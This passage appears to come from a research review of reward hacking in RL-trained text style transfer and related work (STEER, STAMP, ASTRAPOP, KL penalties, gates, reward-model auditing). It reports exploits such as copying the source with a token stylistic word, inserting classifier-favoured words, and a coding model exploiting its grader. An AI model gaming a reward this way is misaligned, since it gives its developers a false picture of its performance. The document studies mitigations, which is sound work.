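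Other recent methods constrain something more specific than the overall distance. Zhao and colleagues use a KL penalty designed to preserve a reference persona. In their coding experiment, the model exploited the grader between 42% and 55% of the time without this penalty and at most 0.2% of the time with it, under every prompt they tested, and it kept its gains in accuracy. For text rewriting, it is unclear what persona would represent faithfulness to the source.

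*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) looks at changes in a model's weights instead of its outputs. It treats reward hacking as drift in the main direction of those changes and keeps training aligned with a direction the developer trusts, which substantially delayed the hacking. To use this method for rewriting, a developer would first have to find a trusted direction, perhaps by training on a small set of checked, faithful rewrites.

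Ma and colleagues' alternative comes closest to comparing a rewrite with its source. They show the reference model the original request and the policy's response, and prompt it to correct errors while repeating everything else word for word. The policy then learns from the corrected version. If the response is good, the reference model returns it unchanged, which puts almost no constraint on the policy. The policy can therefore move far from the reference model as long as its outputs remain sound. On four programming tests, this method's average score was 30.8% higher than that of DAPO, a strong reinforcement learning method.

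In style transfer, the request would include the source text, so the reference model could detect missing or invented content and correct it. But Ma and colleagues use a correction only if it earns a higher reward than the original response. With a style-only reward, that rule would discard any correction that restored the meaning but made the text sound less like Shakespeare.

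## Adding a meaning score to the reward and checking the classifier

A KL penalty favours faithful rewrites only where the reference model already does. A reward can favour them directly if it includes a score that compares each rewrite with its source. Researchers built such rewards years before ASTRAPOP and soon found a different loophole in them.

### Copying the source

*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (Gong, Bhat and colleagues, 2019) rewarded a small neural network with a weighted sum of three scores. A classifier's probability for the target style had a weight of 1, and the meaning and fluency scores each had a weight of 0.5. The meaning score came from word mover's distance, which measures how far the words of one sentence must move in a space of word embeddings to match the words of another.

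Gong and colleagues pointed out that an unchanged sentence preserves content best. Adding a meaning term to the reward penalizes lost meaning, but it also rewards copying, so a policy can score well by changing the source just enough to get the target style label from the classifier.

Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, trained GPT-2 to turn positive reviews into negative ones and the reverse. The reward included the similarity between the embeddings of the source and the rewrite. One version, trained on Yelp reviews, learned to put a single strongly emotional word at the start of the sentence and copy the rest almost unchanged. A sentiment classifier assigned the target sentiment to 95.2% of these outputs. When the researchers deleted the first word of each output, the share fell to 58.4%.

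On Amazon reviews, the similarity term didn't keep the rewrites on the same subject as the originals. The word "game" appeared 7,548 times in the negative training reviews and 58 times in the positive ones, so the classifier treated it as a sign of a negative review. The policy learned to replace other nouns with it. Its rewrites of 500 positive reviews contained "game" 291 times, although the originals didn't contain it at all.

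Both experiments reversed the reviewer's opinion, which the strict definition of style transfer excludes. The copying loophole also exists when only the style is supposed to change. For example, a policy could put "Prithee" in front of a modern sentence and copy the rest unchanged.

### STEER: multiplying the scores

Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *STEER*, multiplied the scores instead of adding them:

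V = TSS · MS · F

V is the product of three scores between 0 and 1: TSS, the target style strength from a classifier; MS, the SBERT similarity between source and rewrite; and F, a classifier's probability that the rewrite is grammatical. A copy with a style score of 0.05 therefore can't have a V above 0.05. A prompted GPT-2, one of the systems compared with STEER, often returned its input nearly unchanged. Its average similarity was 75.2 out of 100, slightly above STEER's 73.0, but its average V was 4.4, compared with STEER's 34.3.

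STEER uses the product to select its first training data, the 200,000 best machine-made pairs for each target style. It then trains the model with Quark, a reinforcement learning algorithm that sorts the model's rewrites into bands by reward, labels each rewrite with its band and trains the model to write text that fits the label. Hallinan and colleagues got better results with three labels, one each for style, meaning and fluency, than with a single label for the product, which doesn't show which of the three a poor rewrite failed on. After 15,000 steps, the separate labels had raised similarity from 62.6 to 71.5 and style from 42.8 to 47.0.

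Human ratings give a less favourable picture of the meaning term. Three experts rated 110 rewrites from each of three systems.

| System | SBERT similarity | Human rating of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| STRAP, no reward training | 62.4 | 64.9 |
| STEER | 73.0 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 65.0 to 68.2 | 86.3 |

STEER kept more meaning than STRAP or GPT-3 according to the similarity score it was trained on. But human raters saw almost no difference in meaning between STEER and STRAP, so they mostly did not notice STEER's gain of about ten points in similarity. They rated GPT-3 far above both. STEER's style score was much higher than STRAP's, so its reward training improved style with no loss of meaning that the raters could see.

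### STAMP: adjustable weights and repeated rounds

Liu and May kept the product in their system, STAMP, and let the weight of each score change during training.

They began with a stronger supervised model. A paraphraser generated 20 versions of each text, and they kept the one closest in meaning. They trained inverse paraphrasers on these, as in STRAP, then ran the whole pipeline up to 90 times on each source text to produce candidate rewrites. To select among the candidates, they used the usual product but raised similarity to the eighth power, so a similarity of 0.9 counts about 2.6 times as much as one of 0.8. They trained the final supervised model to produce the selected rewrite directly from the source, so details that a paraphraser might drop are at least available to it.

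CPO training then ran for up to ten rounds. In each round, the current model wrote ten rewrites of every text, and CPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The resulting model wrote the candidates for the next round. The reward was

R = TSS^α · MS^β · F^γ

These exponents are weights, and β here is the exponent on meaning, not the KL coefficient. Suppose one rewrite scores 0.9 on style, 0.5 on meaning and 0.9 on fluency, and another scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With all exponents at 1, the first wins by 0.405 to 0.360, although it has lost much more of the meaning. Raising β to 2 makes the second win by 0.288 to 0.203.

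To set the exponents, Liu and May counted reversed pairs, in which the winner scores lower than the loser on one of the three qualities. They first raised α until fewer pairs were reversed on style than on meaning or fluency. Next they raised β as far as they could while meaning still had more reversed pairs than style. They then raised γ as far as they could while fluency still had more than either. They capped each exponent at 6 and repeated the calculation every round. The procedure therefore prioritizes style first and meaning second. In the example, if α also rises to 2, the stylish rewrite wins again, by 0.182 to 0.144.

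The main comparison used one 7-billion-parameter base model for all four systems and the reward's own scorers for evaluation.

| System | Reward | Style, 11 styles | Meaning, 11 styles | Fluency, 11 styles | Style, formality | Meaning, formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRAP | None | 0.382 | 0.626 | 0.759 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| ASTRAPOP | Style | 0.542 | 0.600 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.734 |
| STEER | Style, meaning, fluency | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.905 | 0.951 | 0.776 |
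| STAMP | Style, meaning, fluency | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.958 | 0.921 |

ASTRAPOP's style-only reward reduced similarity more for some targets than for others, which the averages don't show. When the target was the Bible, it raised the style score from STRAP's 0.482 to 0.736, but similarity fell from 0.373 to 0.273. For Shakespeare, similarity fell only from 0.508 to 0.460. STAMP's similarity was 0.640 for the Bible and 0.792 for Shakespeare, though its biblical rewrites had a lower style score than ASTRAPOP's. Some of STAMP's advantage comes from its supervised stage, which already scored 0.264 on the product of the three scores, compared with STRAP's 0.158.

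A separate run tested the effect of the weights by fixing all exponents at 1. On the eleven-style data, similarity fell severely over the rounds, but the product of the three scores ended slightly higher than in the weighted version. Choosing between the two runs by that product would therefore have favored the one that lost more meaning. On the formality data, the weights made little difference. Liu and May attribute this to formality being an easier task, where good style and good meaning occur together more often.

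Seven language-processing experts rated 55 rewrites from each of three systems for meaning preservation and fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2. STAMP averaged 1.48 for meaning and STEER 1.24, a significant difference. GPT-3.5, prompted with five examples, also averaged 1.48, but it barely changed the style of most texts. STAMP's rewrites were the least fluent, averaging 1.57 against 1.84 for STEER and 1.79 for GPT-3.5.

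STAMP's rewrites of the song lyric show both progress and new errors across rounds. After the first round it wrote "I am sorry that's it is o'er", which reverses the meaning. After the fifth it kept the meaning but added "Nor sorry that I did not know it", which has no basis in the lyric. After the ninth it wrote "I am not sorry That 'tis o'er." Other rewrites still contained repetition and invention, which Liu and May take as a sign that the reward doesn't capture everything they wanted.

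CPO has no KL penalty and each round starts from the previous round's model, so nothing keeps the final model close to the first supervised one. If every round doubled the odds of a certain kind of invented sentence, and that kind appeared in 0.1% of rewrites at the start, it would appear in about a third of them after nine rounds. If the meaning score detects the invention, fresh scoring can stop this by making such a rewrite the loser in the next round. The stopping rule doesn't help, because it depends only on when the style score on validation texts begins to fall, not on meaning.

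### Sums, products and gates

The formula that combines the style and meaning scores determines which trade-offs between style and meaning increase a policy's reward. The table compares four hypothetical rewrites under four rewards. The gate reward equals the style score if the meaning score is at least 0.7, and zero otherwise.

| Rewrite | Style | Meaning score | Sum, equal weights | Sum, style counts double | Product | Gate |
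|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Faithful restyling | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Restyling with a false fact | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Unrelated Shakespeare | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0 |

If the reward is a weighted sum of the style and meaning scores, a given gain in style always makes up for the same loss of meaning. With style weighted double, an unrelated passage in the target style can score higher than a faithful restyling. Multiplying the scores gives a low reward to both an unrelated passage and a copy of the source, but it lets a proportional gain in one score offset a proportional loss in the other. Doubling a style score from 0.1 to 0.2 makes up for halving the meaning score from 1.0 to 0.5, so a policy that starts with weak style can gain a lot by giving up meaning. A gate withholds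 the reward when the meaning score is below a threshold, so the policy can't gain by giving up meaning past that point. It also gives no extra reward for similarity above the threshold, which removes the incentive to copy the source.

All four formulas give the rewrite with the false fact a higher score than the faithful one, because the meaning score doesn't reflect the error, which is common with SBERT. Combining the scores differently can't supply the missing information.

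The story-writing study by Liu, Bahja and colleagues used a reward that weighted style at 0.6, content at 0.3 and completeness at 0.1. The content score came from a language model that rated coherence, characters and readability, and the completeness score checked the length and a required last line. These two terms protect the quality of the story. If a rewriting system used the same weights but replaced the content score with a meaning score, a complete, perfectly styled passage with no relation to its source would get a reward of 0.70. A complete, faithful rewrite with a meaning score of 0.9 would need a style score of 0.55 to match it.

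A model could also raise this reward by copying from its prompt. Each prompt included a passage by the target author, and the style judge compared the finished story with a passage by the same author. Liu, Bahja and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's scores may still depend on shared words and subject matter. They also warn that their small set of 50 plots can encourage repeated patterns that score well, such as similar openings. Their KL penalty did little to constrain the model. The best of the five coefficients they tried was 0.0005, which earned slightly more reward than no penalty.

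The clearest test of removing a content term comes from speech generation. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read lines from Chinese dramas aloud in a style that suits the scene and the character. Their style score measures how well the generated speech helps another model predict the original recording of the same line. To check content, they transcribe the output with a speech recogniser and compute the character error rate against the script. If the error rate exceeds 0.2, the reward is zero. Otherwise, it is the style score plus a constant, minus ten times the error rate.

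| Training | Character errors | Style score (higher is better) | Human rating (0.5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.3% | −4.725 | 3.18 |
| Style and content reward | 1.1% | −4.636 | 3.58 |
| Style reward only | 61.1% | −4.590 | 1.15 |
| Content reward only | 0.8% | −4.752 | 2.33 |

Without the content term, the model learned to end its lines with fixed, repetitive sounds. It got the best style score and the worst human rating. Ren and colleagues had asked the raters to judge style and portrayal, so the low rating suggests that the speech was poor even in style, the only thing the reward measured. The study used a KL coefficient of 0.001, and if that applied to this run too, a penalty that weak did not prevent the failure.

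The experiment removed the gate and the subtraction together, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed. The subtraction is strong by itself, since an error rate of 1.35% lowers the reward by as much as the difference in style score between the supervised model and the style-only one. A gate works best when most outputs already pass, as they probably did here after supervised training. With GRPO, if every output in a group fails, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

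The method is harder to apply to text because a rewrite can be worded in many acceptable ways, unlike a spoken line, which has one correct script. The gate would therefore have to rely on a meaning score, and any false detail that the score misses would pass.

### Held-out scorers and human review

A common way to check a scorer is to evaluate the finished model with scorers that were not used to train it. Hallinan and colleagues did this with their model, STEER, to look for reward hacking. Its combined score fell from 34.3 to 29.4 under the new scorers, but it stayed well ahead of the other systems.

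Liu and May found a similar pattern. Under a new style classifier, STAMP's style score fell from 0.746 to 0.665, while STRAP's fell only from 0.382 to 0.361. STAMP kept about five sixths of its lead over STRAP, and the rest may have been specific to the classifier that supplied the reward. For meaning, they used the entailment-based Mutual Implication Score. STAMP scored 0.754, STEER 0.602 and ASTRAPOP 0.498, which supports the case for a meaning term. But prompted GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 0.781, whereas STAMP had led it on SBERT by 0.801 to 0.735. Human raters scored the two equally.

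A held-out classifier shares a weakness with the original if both learn from the same texts. Liu, Neubig and Wieting rewarded their model with one type of classifier and measured its accuracy with another, and the second classifier accepted 95.2% of the near-copies. Reading the outputs revealed the problem immediately. The researchers also found that some settings scored higher on automatic metrics but not in human evaluation, so they read rewrites of development texts before choosing the weights.

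### Retraining the classifier on current outputs

A developer can also keep training the classifier while the policy changes. Gong and colleagues found that a style classifier trained only in advance was not enough to produce sentences in the target style. They kept training it on human-written sentences in that style, labelled as genuine, and the policy's latest outputs, labelled as fake.

Liu, Neubig and Wieting used the same idea against both of their exploits. For the Yelp reviews, they added a fluency reward and a second network that learned to tell the model's outputs from real sentences. Deleting the first word then lowered accuracy only from 94.2% to 88.2%. For the Amazon reviews, they updated the sentiment classifier during training, and the number of times "game" appeared in rewrites of positive reviews fell from 291 to 26. Measured accuracy also fell, from 83.2% to 62.2%, which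 suggests that much of the earlier success had come from the exploit.

These labels can be assigned automatically, because every output of the policy counts as a fake. But this makes them crude, since a perfect rewrite gets the same label as a bad one. They also carry no information about meaning, because the classifier isn't given the source, so a fluent, human-sounding sentence on another subject can pass. People would have to compare the policy's latest rewrites with their sources to correct a meaning score in this way, and none of the rewriting systems described here collected such labels during training.

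### Auditing and editing reward models

Two methods from 2026 examine the reward model itself. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, a technique used at OpenAI to turn a reward model into a written rubric. A language model proposes grading instructions, a second model follows them to pick the better answer in each pair, and reinforcement learning favours the instructions that make the second model's choices agree most with the reward model's.

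For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users, one of the best rubrics described usable content such as code and lists as "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Another reward model judged the appearance of web pages. It preferred a page with a better layout despite its broken buttons, and its rubric ranked visual presentation above function. A developer might use rubrics in the same way to discover that a style classifier rewards essays for mentioning cricket.

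Such a rubric is only an approximation. For the chat users' reward model, the rubrics matched its choices about 76% of the time on new pairs, leaving much of its behaviour unexplained. The method has been useful for finding faults but is untested for repairing them. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether removing an unwanted preference from the rubric and training on the edited version would produce a better policy.

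The second method does attempt a repair. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, work with reward models that compute their score as w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the answer and w is a fixed list of weights. They collect pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, select those where the reward model prefers the flawed answer, and average the difference in h. This gives a direction for each type of flaw. If P is the projection onto all these directions, the new weights are

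w_new = w − αPw

When α is 1, moving along those directions no longer changes the score. Larger values of α reverse the preference. The edit needs no further training.

Liu, Bo and colleagues tested eight reward models on flaws such as invented legal authorities and missing caveats. On the types of flaw they had targeted, their results table shows that the models preferred the good answer in about 86% of pairs on average, up from about 62%. Their summary gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning on the same examples helped less.

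The edit did not target the category closest to the problem in style transfer, where polished writing hides errors of fact or logic. The average in that category fell slightly, from 79.8% to 78.7%, with three reward models improving and four getting worse. The edit thus corrects the flaws it has examples of but doesn't reliably correct others. These results also concern fixed pairs of answers, and a policy trained against the edited model might find new errors.

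A similar edit could make a style classifier less sensitive to cricket or place names, given pairs of texts that differ mainly in those details. It would not help the classifier detect lost meaning, because the classifier never receives the source text.
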